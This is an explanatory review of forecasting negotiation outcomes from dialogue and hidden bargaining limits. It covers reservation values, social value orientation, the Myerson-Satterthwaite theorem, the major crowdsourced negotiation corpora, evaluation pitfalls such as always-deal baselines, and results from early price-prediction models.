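# Forecasting deals and their fairness in automated negotiation: combining dialogue with hidden bargaining limits

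## What does each side know and hide in a mixed-motive negotiation?

In a mixed-motive negotiation, both sides gain from agreeing but want different terms. The buyer and seller of a house, for example, both prefer a sale to no sale, but the buyer wants a lower price and the seller a higher one. Job offers work the same way. Economists and psychologists have studied such bargaining for decades. Computer scientists try to build programs that negotiate, and programs that follow a negotiation between other parties and forecast how it will end.

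Both kinds of program face the same difficulty because everyone hears the words, but each side keeps private many of the facts that decide what a deal is worth. Those facts make up the game state: the items on offer, their value to each side, budgets, alternatives and current offers. In *Bridging Semantics and Strategy*, Singh (2026) names three things that bargainers usually cannot observe in each other: budget limits, outside alternatives and social value orientation, which is the weight a person gives to someone else's payoff.

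### One price

Suppose a seller will accept no less than 80 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than 100. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each should accept. A reservation value usually comes from a party's BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), which is what the party gets if it walks away. If a nearby shop sells the same bicycle for 100, the buyer has no reason to pay a private seller more than that. If the shop cuts its price to 90, the buyer's limit also falls to 90, even though the buyer likes the bicycle as much as before.

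The prices between 80 and 100 make up the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA), the set of deals that leave every party better off than walking away. Researchers measure each party's gain with a utility, a number for what an outcome is worth to that party. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models that haggle over a price, uses the simplest version. The buyer's utility is its reservation value minus the price, the seller's is the price minus its reservation value, and both get zero if the talks fail. At a price of 87, the buyer gains 13 and the seller 7. The sum, 20, is the surplus, the total gain over both parties' alternatives. The surplus is the same at every price in the zone, so the price only determines how the parties split it.

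Zhang and colleagues count a price of exactly 80 as acceptable, even though the seller gains nothing from it. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on business-school exercises, leaves that price out of the zone, because a party that gains nothing may prefer to walk away and avoid the effort and risk.

In a benchmark from *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the seller will accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer will pay no more than $235,000. The benchmark measures how aggressive an opening offer is by its distance from the midpoint, $230,000. A bargainer who knows only its own limit cannot compute that midpoint.

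If the bicycle buyer has a budget of 70, no zone of agreement remains, because the seller will not go below 80. A sale would still create a surplus of 20, since the bicycle is worth 100 to the buyer and 80 to the seller. A buyer's limit is the lower of its budget, which is the most it can pay, and its reservation value, which is the most it should pay. Zhu and colleagues write such a limit as a hard constraint by giving any outcome that breaks it a utility of minus infinity, so that no gain elsewhere can make up for it.

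They describe two ways for a zone to be empty. Either every possible outcome breaks somebody's hard constraint, or a few outcomes break none but each leaves at least one party no better off than its alternative. The buyer with 70 is an example of the second, because prices up to 70 fit the budget but all fall short of what the seller needs. If the seller signed at 70, the deal would be individually irrational, meaning that it leaves a party worse off than its alternative. From here on, a feasible deal is one that the rules and resources allow and that also lies in the zone. (Zhu and colleagues use "feasible" more loosely, for anything that breaks no hard constraint.)

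When the most a buyer can pay is less than the least a seller will accept, the right result is no deal. Zhang and colleagues include such cases on purpose and count any agreement in them as a failure. These cases are hard because neither side can recognise one from what it knows. A buyer who has 70 and hears an asking price of 95 does not know whether the seller's minimum is 60, which would allow a deal, or 80, which would not.

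### Several issues at once

When a negotiation covers more than one item, the surplus itself can grow or shrink. *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), which presents a corpus of 1,030 written negotiations between crowd workers, includes one conversation that shows how. Two players play campsite neighbours and divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. The researchers gave each player a private ranking of the three items. A package of the top item is worth 5 points, the middle item 4 and the lowest 3, and each point adds 8.33 cents to the player's pay. If either player walks away, both get 5 points.

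The first player, P1, values water at 5, food at 4 and firewood at 3. The other, P2, values food at 5, firewood at 4 and water at 3. Neither sees the other's numbers.

P2 first asks for firewood, their middle priority, and never says that food matters most to them. P1 answers frankly that firewood matters little and that extra water would be much better. P2 then says that water is "a little important to us too" and suggests taking more food in return for giving it up, though P2 had privately noted before the talk that their group does not drink water that often. P2 offers P1 all the water in exchange for all the food, but P1 refuses and asks for one package of food. P2 reminds P1 of the remark about fires and proposes to take all the firewood and let P1 keep the one food package, and they agree.

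P1 leaves with three packages of water and one of food, worth 3 × 5 + 1 × 4 = 19 points. P2 has two of food and three of firewood, worth 2 × 5 + 3 × 4 = 22 points, so together they earn 41.

This pair can earn at most 42 together, which happens when each package goes to whoever values it more. P1 then gets all the water, and P2 gets all the food and firewood.

| Outcome | P1 | P2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
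| The deal they made | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Every package to whoever values it more | 15 | 27 | 42 |
| P1 takes everything | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Walking away | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The single food package that P1 held out for gained P1 4 points and lost P2 5, so the pair's total fell by one point. Negotiation researchers call enlarging the total *value creation* and taking a bigger share of it *value claiming*. Here, P1 claimed a much bigger share while slightly reducing the total.

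How much value the players can create depends on how differently they rank the items. If they rank them the same way, any division of all nine gives 36 points in total. If they agree only on the top item or only on the bottom one, the best total is 39. Otherwise it is 42, as with P1 and P2. Players do not know at the start which case they are in, and Chawla and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people tend to assume the other side wants exactly what they want. Players in their own study still found some of the extra value, since joint points rose with the pairing's potential (correlation 0.425).

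The zone of possible agreement is very wide in this game, since 56 of the 64 ways to divide the nine packages give both players more than the 5 points they get for walking away. Singh describes the corpus as containing private BATNA values, but in the design Chawla and colleagues report, everyone gets the same score for walking away, and the players hide their priorities instead.

### Caring about the other side's payoff

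The arithmetic above assumes that each player cares only about their own points. People differ in how much they care about the other side's outcome, and the standard measure of this is social value orientation (SVO). Psychologists assess it by asking people to divide points or money with a stranger, without bargaining.

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced the version known as the slider measure. It has six questions, and each offers a range of possible splits. One range runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other person to 50 for oneself and 100 for the other. Another fixes one's own payoff at 85 and lets the other's vary between 85 and 15, so that generosity costs nothing there, and neither does spite. The researcher averages the six amounts that a person kept and the six that they gave, and turns the two averages into an angle:

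SVO angle = arctan [ (average to other − 50) / (average to self − 50) ]

Subtracting 50 moves the starting point of the angle to an even 50–50 split. Someone who always takes the most for themselves, and leaves the other person 50 when their own payoff is fixed, averages 92.5 for self and 50 for the other, giving an angle of 0 degrees. Someone who always picks the largest combined total, and chooses 75–75 when all the totals are equal, averages 80 for each person, giving an angle of 45 degrees. Murphy and colleagues classify people above 57.15 degrees as altruists, from 22.45 to 57.15 as prosocial, from −12.04 to 22.45 as individualists, and below −12.04 as competitors. When 46 people took the test twice, a week apart, 41 landed in the same class and the two sets of angles correlated at 0.915.

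The older test, the *Triple Dominance Measure of Social Value Orientation*, has nine questions with three options each. In the first question, a person can choose 480 points for each side (prosocial), 540 for themselves and 280 for the other (individualistic), or 480 for themselves and 80 for the other (competitive). The competitive option gives the chooser no more than the even split, so its only attraction is the 400-point lead. A person who gives six or more answers of one type is classified as that type, and anyone else is unclassified. Researchers often merge individualists and competitors into one class, proself, meaning people who care mainly about their own outcome. Chawla and colleagues used this two-way division, citing the 1997 study behind the older test, and counted 463 prosocial players, 364 proself and 19 unclassified.

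Merging competitors with individualists loses information. Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors?*, gave both tests to 8,021 people in 31 countries and regions and found that competitors trusted other people less than individualists did. The older test labelled 13.7% of participants competitors and the slider measure only 2.7%, partly because many of the slider's questions have no distinctly competitive option. In earlier studies, the two tests put only about 70% of people in the same class. Liu and colleagues estimate that the most agreement possible is roughly 80%, given how consistently people answer each test. SVO labels are therefore useful but noisy inputs to a forecast.

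Even a correct label may not be enough to predict a player's choice. Suppose P1 could choose between the deal they struck, which gives P1 19 points and P2 22, and the deal with the highest total, which gives them 15 and 27. An individualist prefers 19 points to 15, and a competitor prefers trailing by 3 points to trailing by 12. A prosocial player who dislikes inequality also chooses 19 and 22, but one who wants the largest joint total chooses 15 and 27. The label "prosocial" covers both, so Murphy and colleagues wrote nine optional questions to tell them apart.

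### Worthwhile deals that fail

Hidden limits can prevent a good deal even when neither side makes a mistake. In the earlier example, without the budget problem, the seller has a floor of 80 and the buyer has a ceiling of 100. The seller does better by acting as if the floor were higher, and the buyer by acting as if the ceiling were lower. If both exaggerate enough, they miss a sale that would have helped them both.

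Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no set of rules for trade between one seller and one buyer can close every deal in which the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The proof assumes that each side knows its own value for the object and treats the other's as a random draw from a known range, and that the two ranges overlap. It also assumes that each side acts in its own interest, that taking part is voluntary, so neither side expects to lose by joining in, whatever its value, and that no outsider puts in money.

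The proof covers haggling, sealed bids and every other procedure because of the revelation principle. Whatever strategies the two sides would settle on in a bargaining game, a broker could ask both for their true values and play those strategies for them, with the same result. So it is enough to study brokers with whom each side does best by being honest. A broker who completes every worthwhile sale has to leave each side enough profit to make honesty its best choice, and the two profits add up to more than the total gain from the sales.

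Suppose, for example, that both values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The best possible scheme then makes a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25, so a seller at 80 and a buyer at 100 don't trade. One simple procedure does this well. Each side names a price in secret, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite take from earlier work by Chatterjee and Samuelson, a buyer bids two thirds of their value plus 8.33. Even a buyer at 100 bids only 75, which is too low for a seller at 80. About 44% of pairs with something to gain fail to trade. The loss in money is smaller, about 16% of the possible gains, because the pairs that fail to trade are those with the least to gain.

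The result assumes that every value in the two ranges is possible, and Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which each side has only two possible values and one fixed price closes every worthwhile deal. The result also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however rich or poor they are. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. The theorem also concerns the sale of an object for money, and the campsite game involves no such sale.

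Where the theorem applies, some deals fail because each side's limit is private, not because anyone made an error. The theorem doesn't identify which ones, and a particular seller at 80 may simply have been stubborn. Even a forecaster who knew both limits, and could see that a zone of agreement existed, would sometimes be wrong to predict a deal.

### What there is to forecast

Forecasting software like Singh's predicts whether the parties reach a deal, what payoff each side gets, and how large the gap between the two payoffs is. For the campsite pair, the correct predictions are a deal, payoffs of 19 and 22, and a gap of 3. If the pair had walked away, the correct predictions would have been no deal, payoffs of 5 each, and a gap of 0.

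The gap is the difference between the two payoffs, but a program can forecast the payoffs well and the gap badly, or the reverse. If P1 earns 19 points and P2 earns 22, a program that predicts 20.5 for each is off by only 1.5 points per player but predicts no gap. One that predicts 9 and 12 gets the gap right but is off by 10 points on each payoff. Singh also measures the gap without a sign, so a forecast of 22 for P1 and 19 for P2 would get a perfect gap score with the winner and loser swapped.

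## What do the standard negotiation datasets record?

A program that learns to forecast negotiations needs many past examples that record the dialogue, each side's private information and the outcome. Real bargaining rarely produces such records, since a car dealer doesn't write down the lowest price they would have accepted. Researchers have therefore mostly created their own datasets by paying strangers on crowdsourcing sites to bargain over text chat, either giving each player private numbers or asking for them beforehand. These datasets differ in which information is kept private, what is recorded and how often negotiations end without a deal.

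### Dividing a pile

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) had two players divide a pile of five to seven books, hats and balls. Both players saw the same pile, but each had private values for the objects, set so that the whole pile was worth 10 points to each player. For example, with one book, two hats and three balls, one player might value the book at 4, each hat at 3 and the balls at 0, while the other values the book at 1, the hats at 0 and each ball at 3. If the first player takes the book and hats and the second takes the balls, they score 10 and 9.

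When one player marks that they have a deal, both separately enter the split they think they agreed on. If the entries differ, both score zero. After ten turns the players may also stop without a deal, and then both score zero.

The rules of DealOrNoDeal require every object to be worth something to at least one player, so there is always a split that gives both players more than zero. A zone of possible agreement therefore exists in every game, and players miss out on points whenever they fail to agree. Even so, only 80.1% of the corpus's 5,808 dialogues ended in agreement. In some of the others, the players thought they had a deal but entered different versions of it. The usual deal or no-deal label does not distinguish these misunderstandings from real deadlocks.

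Each DealOrNoDeal record holds the objects, their values, the conversation and the final split, but no personal information about the players. CaSiNo, the camping corpus of Chawla and colleagues, uses a similar game but records much more. Its 846 players first gave their age, gender, ethnicity and education, and took tests of social value orientation and the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They then watched a video on how to negotiate and wrote down reasons for the priorities the researchers had assigned them. One player whose top item was firewood wrote, "my dog has fleas, the fire repels them." After negotiating, players rated how satisfied they were with the result and how much they liked their opponent.

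A copy of these records on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, stores SVO only as "prosocial" or "proself", without the underlying answers. Both players in the camping example are labelled "proself". Only 846 people took part in the 1,030 two-player dialogues, so each appears more than twice on average. A random split of the dialogues into training and test sets will therefore put many people in both, and a program may score well partly by recognising individuals.

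Researchers still borrow the design, as in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), which tests software negotiators on 43 pairs of camping scenarios. The two scenarios in a pair share the public setting but differ in which divisions benefit the partner.

### Haggling over a price

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced CraigslistBargain, a corpus of 6,682 dialogues intended to be closer to real sales. Crowd workers played buyer and seller, using 1,402 advertisements copied from Craigslist, a classified-ads site, for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics. Both players saw the listing price, and the buyer also got a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it. Either player could make a formal offer at any time or quit.

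The target is only a price to aim for, so a buyer can pay more. In one dialogue, the seller lists a television at $275 and the buyer's target is $192. They settle at $225, and the seller agrees to deliver it. That is $33 above the target, and the record doesn't include the most the buyer would have paid. The seller received no private price, so He and colleagues set the seller's bottom line at 70% of the listing price when training their software.

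So no one can compute the zone of possible agreement from the data, even though this is a price negotiation. The payoffs are also a convention. He and colleagues give the buyer a utility of 1 at the target price, the seller a utility of 1 at the listing price, and both a utility of zero at the midpoint, which for the television is $233.50. The sale at $225 is then worth about +0.2 to the buyer and −0.2 to the seller, and delivery does not affect either utility. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (2022) classes the corpus as distributive, meaning that one side mostly wins at the other's expense. That is true of the price, but a seller who lives nearby may find it cheaper to deliver the television than to lower the price.

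*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) keeps the Craigslist listings, adds 930 Amazon products and draws new private limits for both sides at random. For the $275 television, the seller's minimum would fall between $82.50 and about $124, and the buyer's maximum between $55 and about $289. By the study's formulas, roughly one Craigslist scenario in five has no zone of agreement. No people have negotiated under these limits, so there are no human conversations to pair with them.

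In *FishBargain*, Kong, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 11,130 bargaining conversations between real buyers and sellers on Xianyu, a large Chinese resale site. The goods span 1,492 categories, compared with six in the Craigslist corpus. The conversations are more realistic because people had their own money at stake, but they had no assigned price limits that a researcher could look up. Kong and colleagues kept only chats that contained bargaining, and they don't report how many ended in a sale.

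### Jobs and grievances

Yamaguchi, Iwasa and Fujita (2021), in *Dialogue Act-based Breakdown Detection in Negotiation Dialogues*, built a corpus of 2,639 job interviews in which a recruiter and an applicant negotiate the hourly salary, days off, position, company and city. Each player has private weights for the importance of each issue and the value of each option. The value of a company can depend on the position.

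By their count, a typical interview has 9,920 possible packages, while a DealOrNoDeal game has 22.5 possible splits on average. The extra choice made good deals harder to find. Only 13.4% of the agreed job packages were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other package would have helped one player without hurting the other, compared with 75.0% of DealOrNoDeal agreements. A forecaster that assumes agreed deals are efficient would do tolerably on DealOrNoDeal but badly on the job interviews.

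In all these games the researchers decide what the players want, whereas *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) lets the players decide. Its corpus is about a dispute, which differs from ordinary deal-making because the two parties already have a relationship that has gone wrong. A buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller believes the item was correct and all sales were final. Each has posted a nasty review of the other, and each player reads a different version of events.

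Before they talk, each player divides 100 points among four issues: the refund, the two reviews and an apology. These points later determine the player's bonus. Hale and colleagues measure attitudes to risk and cultural ideas about dignity, face and honour, but not social value orientation (SVO). After the talk, players guess the other side's priorities and report how they feel about the result, the process, themselves and their partner.

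The researchers recruited 4,061 people from more than 75 countries. The 749 players who had no suitable partner within seven minutes argued with the language model GPT-4 instead. Judging by the counts by country, the other 3,312 formed 1,656 human pairs. Anyone who trains a forecaster of human behaviour on this corpus should separate the two groups, since GPT-4 took part in almost a third of the dialogues.

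| Corpus | Dialogues | Issues | Private to each player | SVO label | Outcome on file | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DealOrNoDeal | 5,808 | Split of books, hats and balls | Value of each object | None | Final split | 19.9% |
| CraigslistBargain | 6,682 | Price, plus any side offers | Buyer's target price; nothing for the seller | None | Final price | 25.1% |
| Job interview | 2,639 | Salary, days off, position, company, city | Weights on issues and options | None | Final terms | 7.1% |
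| CaSiNo | 1,030 | Split of food, water and firewood | Ranking of items, with reasons | Prosocial or proself | Final split, points, satisfaction, liking of opponent | 3.5% |
| KODIS | 2,405, of which 749 with GPT-4 | Refund, two reviews, apology | Own point weights, own version of events | None (culture and risk scales) | Final terms, points, feelings about the outcome | About 18% of human pairs |

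CaSiNo is the only one of these five datasets with SVO labels, so any finding about how SVO improves forecasts on them comes from 846 American crowd workers playing one camping game.

### How pay and rules shape the talk

Lewis and colleagues paid 15 cents per dialogue plus a 5-cent bonus for the maximal score of 10, which the game's values prevent both players from reaching in the same dialogue. A player who settled for an ordinary compromise therefore earned little or no more than one who gave up. The talk is correspondingly thin, and Chawla and colleagues observe that most of these dialogues are mainly exchanges of offers, with lines like "i want the ball and 2 books". They attribute this to the objects, because players have no reason to want a hat and so have nothing to say about it.

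He and colleagues found that turns average 15.5 words in the Craigslist dataset and 7.6 in DealOrNoDeal. The Craigslist vocabulary is also more than four times larger, even with numbers excluded. Some of this richness came about because He and colleagues encouraged their workers to embellish the goods and bargain over extras.

The camping dialogues are richer still, at 22 words or word fragments per message, and the study's design contributed to that too. The training video urged players to open high, discuss their preferences, express emotion and argue from personal needs. Three annotators later labelled 396 of the dialogues, and apart from small talk the most common tactic was arguing from one's own need. Because the players were coached to do this, its frequency doesn't establish how strangers bargain without coaching.

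The pay scheme also sets what players receive if they don't reach a deal. CaSiNo players earned $2 for taking part and up to $3 more for points. Walking away earned 5 points, or about 42 cents, while an even split between two players with the same priorities was worth $1.50 each. This walk-away payoff, the BATNA, is the same for both players in all 1,030 records, and both know it. It therefore can't help a forecaster tell one negotiation from another, and any improvement on this corpus after adding it as an input must have some other cause.

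The KODIS bonus was also up to $3, but an impasse paid 70 cents. A player needed more than 23 of their 100 points to earn more from a deal than from an impasse, whereas a camper needed more than 5 out of 36, or 14%. Because KODIS players choose their own weights, some pairs may have no zone of agreement. If the buyer puts all 100 points on removing the seller's review and the seller puts all 100 on keeping it, one of them scores nothing under any settlement.

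The length of a dialogue depends partly on the rules. DealOrNoDeal players could not declare a deadlock until they had taken ten turns, while Craigslist players could quit at any time. A long conversation may therefore be a sign of failure in DealOrNoDeal but of agreement on Craigslist. In *Breakdown Detection in Negotiation Dialogues (Student Abstract)*, Yamaguchi and Fujita (2020) suspected that some of their models had learned to treat short dialogues as failures.

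### How often do talks fail?

The no-deal shares in the table run from 3.5% to 25.1%, and some of them differ between papers. Yamaguchi and Fujita found agreement in 74.9% of the Craigslist dialogues. The later job-interview study by Yamaguchi and colleagues excluded conversations of fewer than three turns, which seldom contain any bargaining. This lowered the failure rate from about 25% to 18.9% for Craigslist and from 7.1% to 4.9% for the job interviews. For DealOrNoDeal, Yamaguchi and colleagues counted 6,251 dialogues with 76.2% agreement, while Lewis and colleagues reported 5,808 dialogues with 80.1% agreement.

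Agreement rates also depend on who is negotiating. When He and colleagues later recruited new workers to compare with their bots, human pairs agreed on 91% of Craigslist sales. Nobody has published a base rate for human haggling that a forecaster could use across settings.

Researchers explain the differences in failure rates between corpora in several ways. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that their job interviews mostly succeeded because players could propose up to three draft agreements, while players in the older games could propose only one. Hale and colleagues attribute the difference between their 18% failure rate and CaSiNo's 3.5% to anger and entrenched positions. In their transcripts, sellers do answer anger with anger in the disputes that fail. But their players also had a better alternative to a deal, relative to what was at stake, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

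The camping dataset records 36 walk-aways in 1,030 dialogues. Cleaning also lowered this count by an unknown amount, because Chawla and colleagues removed sessions in which someone disconnected, and a player who quit in disgust looks the same as one with a bad connection.

Some studies remove failures altogether. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) excludes no-deal dialogues from both CaSiNo and DealOrNoDeal in order to study the agreements. That is reasonable for its purpose, but a model trained this way has never seen talks fail. (The study also describes the CaSiNo priorities as public, which they were not.)

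High agreement rates also occur outside crowdsourced data. When Zhu and colleagues had students on a negotiation course bargain with language models, 92.1% of the 89 in-class sessions and 92.7% of the 55 take-home sessions ended in a deal.

### The always-deal guess

When most negotiations succeed, a program can look accurate without using the text of the dialogues. If it always predicts a deal, its accuracy (the share of correct predictions) equals *p*, the share of dialogues that end in a deal.

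Researchers often report an F1 score too, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the program's "deal" answers that were right, here *p*. Recall is the share of actual deals that it labelled as deals, here 1, since it never says anything else. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

Always predicting a deal gives an F1 score of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of dialogues that end in a deal. At *p* = 0.96, close to the rate in the camping corpus, the score is 1.92 / 1.96 = 0.980. At *p* = 0.80, the DealOrNoDeal rate, it is 1.60 / 1.80 = 0.889. A forecaster with an F1 of 0.97 on camping dialogues therefore does worse than always predicting a deal.

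Always guessing that a dialogue will end in a deal can even produce fewer mistakes than a useful forecaster. For example, a forecaster might catch half of all failures and wrongly flag one deal in 32. In 1,000 dialogues at *p* = 0.96, where *p* is the share that end in a deal, it misses 20 of the 40 failures and wrongly flags 30 of the 960 deals, for a total of 50 mistakes, compared with 40 for the guess. At *p* = 0.80, the forecaster makes 125 mistakes, compared with 200 for the guess.

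| | Accuracy | F1 for deals | F1 for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "deal", *p* = 0.96 | 0.960 | 0.980 | 0 |
| Forecaster, *p* = 0.96 | 0.950 | 0.974 | 0.444 |
| Always "deal", *p* = 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0 |
| Forecaster, *p* = 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.925 | 0.615 |

The last column scores the program using precision and recall for failures, the rare event, instead of deals. The guess scores zero there because it never identifies a failure. This column matters to anyone who wants to warn two negotiators that their talks are about to collapse.

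Yamaguchi and colleagues tested a simple classifier that counts moves such as proposing and disagreeing, and it labelled every dialogue a success. On the filtered job interviews, this always-deal guess is right 95.1% of the time. They judged their models by other measures, which revealed the problem. The classifier scored 0.5, the same as a coin flip, on the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. They also used average precision, which rewards a model for putting the true failures at the top of its list of risky dialogues. A model that can't tell the dialogues apart has an average precision equal to the failure rate, here 0.049.

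Better measures can't make up for having so few failed negotiations. If a researcher tests on a fifth of the camping corpus at a time, each test set contains about seven walk-aways, so detecting one more or one fewer changes recall for failures by about 14 percentage points.

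## How much of the outcome can be predicted from the words alone?

A program that reads a whole negotiation can often find the outcome in the last few lines. In one conversation from the Craigslist corpus, a seller asks $300 for a nearly new bicycle, and the buyer has a private target of $150. The buyer offers $150 and the seller comes down to $225. The buyer then offers $200, and the seller agrees if the buyer will collect the bike that evening. A program that outputs "$200" after reading all this has only found a number in the text. To forecast the price, it has to predict a figure near $200 while the two sides are still far apart.

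Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Early Prediction of Buyer-Seller Negotiation Outcomes*, gave a program this conversation one fifth at a time. It predicted a price of $226 after the first fifth, then $227, $197, $196 and finally $202. The third prediction is the most impressive because the buyer was then offering $150 and the seller was asking $225, whereas both had named $200 by the fourth.

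### Testing a forecast

Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, worked out how to test such forecasts on a related problem. Their programs follow arguments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView and predict whether a discussion will end in a personal attack, much as a negotiation forecaster predicts whether talks will collapse. After every message *t*, the program makes a new forecast from the messages so far:

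forecast at *t* = P(event | messages 1 to *t*)

The programs' input leaves out the final message, because it contains the attack. A fair test on negotiations likewise has to hide the formal "offer" and "accept" actions and the message in which one side says yes.

Tran and colleagues count a model as predicting an attack if its forecast ever rises above a set threshold. Half of their test conversations end in an attack, so always guessing the same outcome is right 50% of the time. The most accurate of 13 models was right 71.0% of the time, and it raised a false alarm in 34.2% of the conversations that stayed civil.

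Under this rule, a program that gives a warning and later withdraws it scores the same as one that keeps it. Tran and colleagues therefore added a measure called forecast recovery, the share of conversations in which the program rightly withdrew a warning minus the share in which it wrongly did so. The language model Mistral 7B scored 2.9% (8.1% − 5.2%), while the most accurate model scored 1.8%. Being able to withdraw a warning matters in bargaining too, because negotiations that turn tense in the middle often end in a deal.

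Researchers often report accuracy by the fraction of the dialogue that the program has seen, as Chawla and colleagues did in the bicycle example. If they also report the accuracy of a simple guess and of a program that sees only the prices named so far, readers can see when the main program stops forecasting the outcome and starts reading it from the dialogue.

However, nobody in a live negotiation knows how long it will last, so nobody knows what fraction of it has passed. If a program's input in a test includes the fact that five messages are half of the conversation, it also reveals that there will be ten, and length can itself be a clue to the outcome. Counting messages or minutes from the start avoids this problem.

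### The first five minutes

In an early study, *Thin Slices of Negotiation*, Curhan and Pentland (2007) recorded people in a simulated job negotiation and used a computer to measure four features of the first five minutes of audio: how much each person spoke, how much they influenced the turn-taking, how much they varied their pitch and volume, and how often they echoed each other. Together, these accounted for 30% of the variation in how well individuals did. The speech patterns associated with success differed between the high-status and low-status sides.

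All four measures concern how people spoke rather than what they said. The result therefore suggests that early behaviour helps predict the outcome, but it doesn't show how well a written transcript would.

### Predicting the price

Chawla and colleagues did work with text, using the Craigslist corpus of He and colleagues. They left out the formal offers and kept only conversations that ended in a sale, which left 3,854 for training and 630 for testing. A prediction counted as correct if it fell within 10% of the agreed price, which for the $200 bicycle means between $180 and $220.

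The simplest useful guess ignores the conversation. It multiplies the listing price by the average ratio of agreed to listing price in the training data, and it is right 56.7% of the time. The researchers compared it with a random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees, and with BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of general text. One version of the random forest used only the product category, the buyer's private target and the latest price each side had named. Another also used about 300 measurements of language, such as the number of questions and the use of emotional words.

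| Share of dialogue seen | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-ratio guess | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Random forest, prices and category | 65.8 | 66.3 | 74.8 | 86.0 | 87.6 |
| Random forest, with language added | 67.2 | 69.1 | 75.3 | 88.8 | 89.5 |
| BERT | 66.6 | 67.9 | 73.9 | 91.4 | 92.4 |

(The figures are percentages of correct predictions.)

Accuracy rises most between 60% and 80% of the dialogue, when many pairs have probably named their final price. Before then, the best program is right about 10 to 19 percentage points more often than the baseline guess, and most of that gain comes from the prices and the buyer's target.

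Chawla and colleagues conclude that language features improve predictions even early on, but the gain at 20% of the dialogue is only 1.4 points, or about nine of the 630 test conversations. In their appendix, adding language increased the random forest's average error in dollars at four of the five stages. After 20% of the dialogue, for example, the error rose from about $126 to $133. Tone and style probably add little to a price forecast once a program has the numbers.

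The programs also can't predict whether the parties will agree, since they were given no examples of failed negotiations. Yamaguchi and colleagues' breakdown detectors are designed to predict this, though the simplest did no better than chance.

### Predicting from sequences of tactics

In *DIALOGRAPH*, Joshi, Balachandran and colleagues (2021) summarised the conversation differently, labelling each Craigslist message with its basic function, such as giving information or proposing a price, and with any of 21 tactics it contained, such as building rapport, offering extras or hedging. Their program, DialoGraph, makes each use of a tactic a node in a graph, links it to later ones, and learns how strongly each earlier tactic should influence its representation of a later one.

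DialoGraph's main job is to write the seller's next message, but Joshi and colleagues also had it predict how well the seller would do. They scored each sale by where the price fell between the buyer's target and the listing price:

*r* = (sale price − buyer's target) / (listing price − buyer's target)

For the Craigslist television that sold for $225, *r* = (225 − 192) / (275 − 192), or about 0.40. Joshi and colleagues divided the scores into five equal-sized classes, so a random guess is right about 20% of the time.

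A version that saw only the messages predicted the outcome correctly 35.2% of the time. DialoGraph reached 53.1%, and a version that replaced the graph with a transformer, the standard design for language models, reached 53.7%. The labels therefore seem to account for the improvement. The graph doesn't make the prediction more accurate, but it does let a person inspect the links between tactics. In the examples that Joshi and colleagues examined, tactics used before the first price proposal had very little influence on later ones.

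This result is hard to compare with the price forecasts. Joshi and colleagues report a single accuracy figure and don't break it down by how much of the conversation the program was given. Their labels also include the formal actions of offering, accepting, rejecting and quitting, so some of the gain from 35.2% to 53.1% may come from labels that reveal how the negotiation ended.

### Which tactics go with good results

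Chawla and colleagues counted seven tactics in the 396 dialogues from the camping corpus that their annotators had labelled, and correlated each player's counts with both players' results. A correlation of 1 means that a tactic's count and a result rise together perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one falls as the other rises.

| Tactic | Own points | Partner's points | Own satisfaction | Partner's satisfaction | Partner's liking for the speaker |
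|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | −0.002 | −0.025 | 0.086* | 0.068 | 0.127* |
| Saying one doesn't need an item | −0.066 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.083* | 0.089* |
| Asking what the partner wants | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.055 |
| Arguing from one's own need | 0.022 | −0.026 | −0.061 | −0.091* | −0.086* |
| Arguing from others' needs, such as children's | −0.045 | −0.174* | −0.101* | −0.160* | −0.113* |
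| Playing down the partner's need | 0.008 | −0.054 | −0.051 | −0.131* | −0.151* |
| Appealing to fairness | −0.084* | −0.090* | −0.159* | −0.185* | −0.180* |

(An asterisk marks a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5% level.)

Chawla and colleagues classify the first three tactics as cooperative and the other four as selfish. The cooperative tactics correlate with better feelings but not significantly with points. Two of the selfish tactics, arguing from others' needs and appealing to fairness, correlate with worse feelings and fewer points for the pair. These correlations barely changed when they controlled for how much extra value each pair could have created.

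All of these links are weak. The strongest in the study is a correlation of −0.196 between a player's appeals to fairness and that player's own liking for the partner. Squaring the correlation shows that the two share about 4% of their variation, which is too little to be much use in forecasting.

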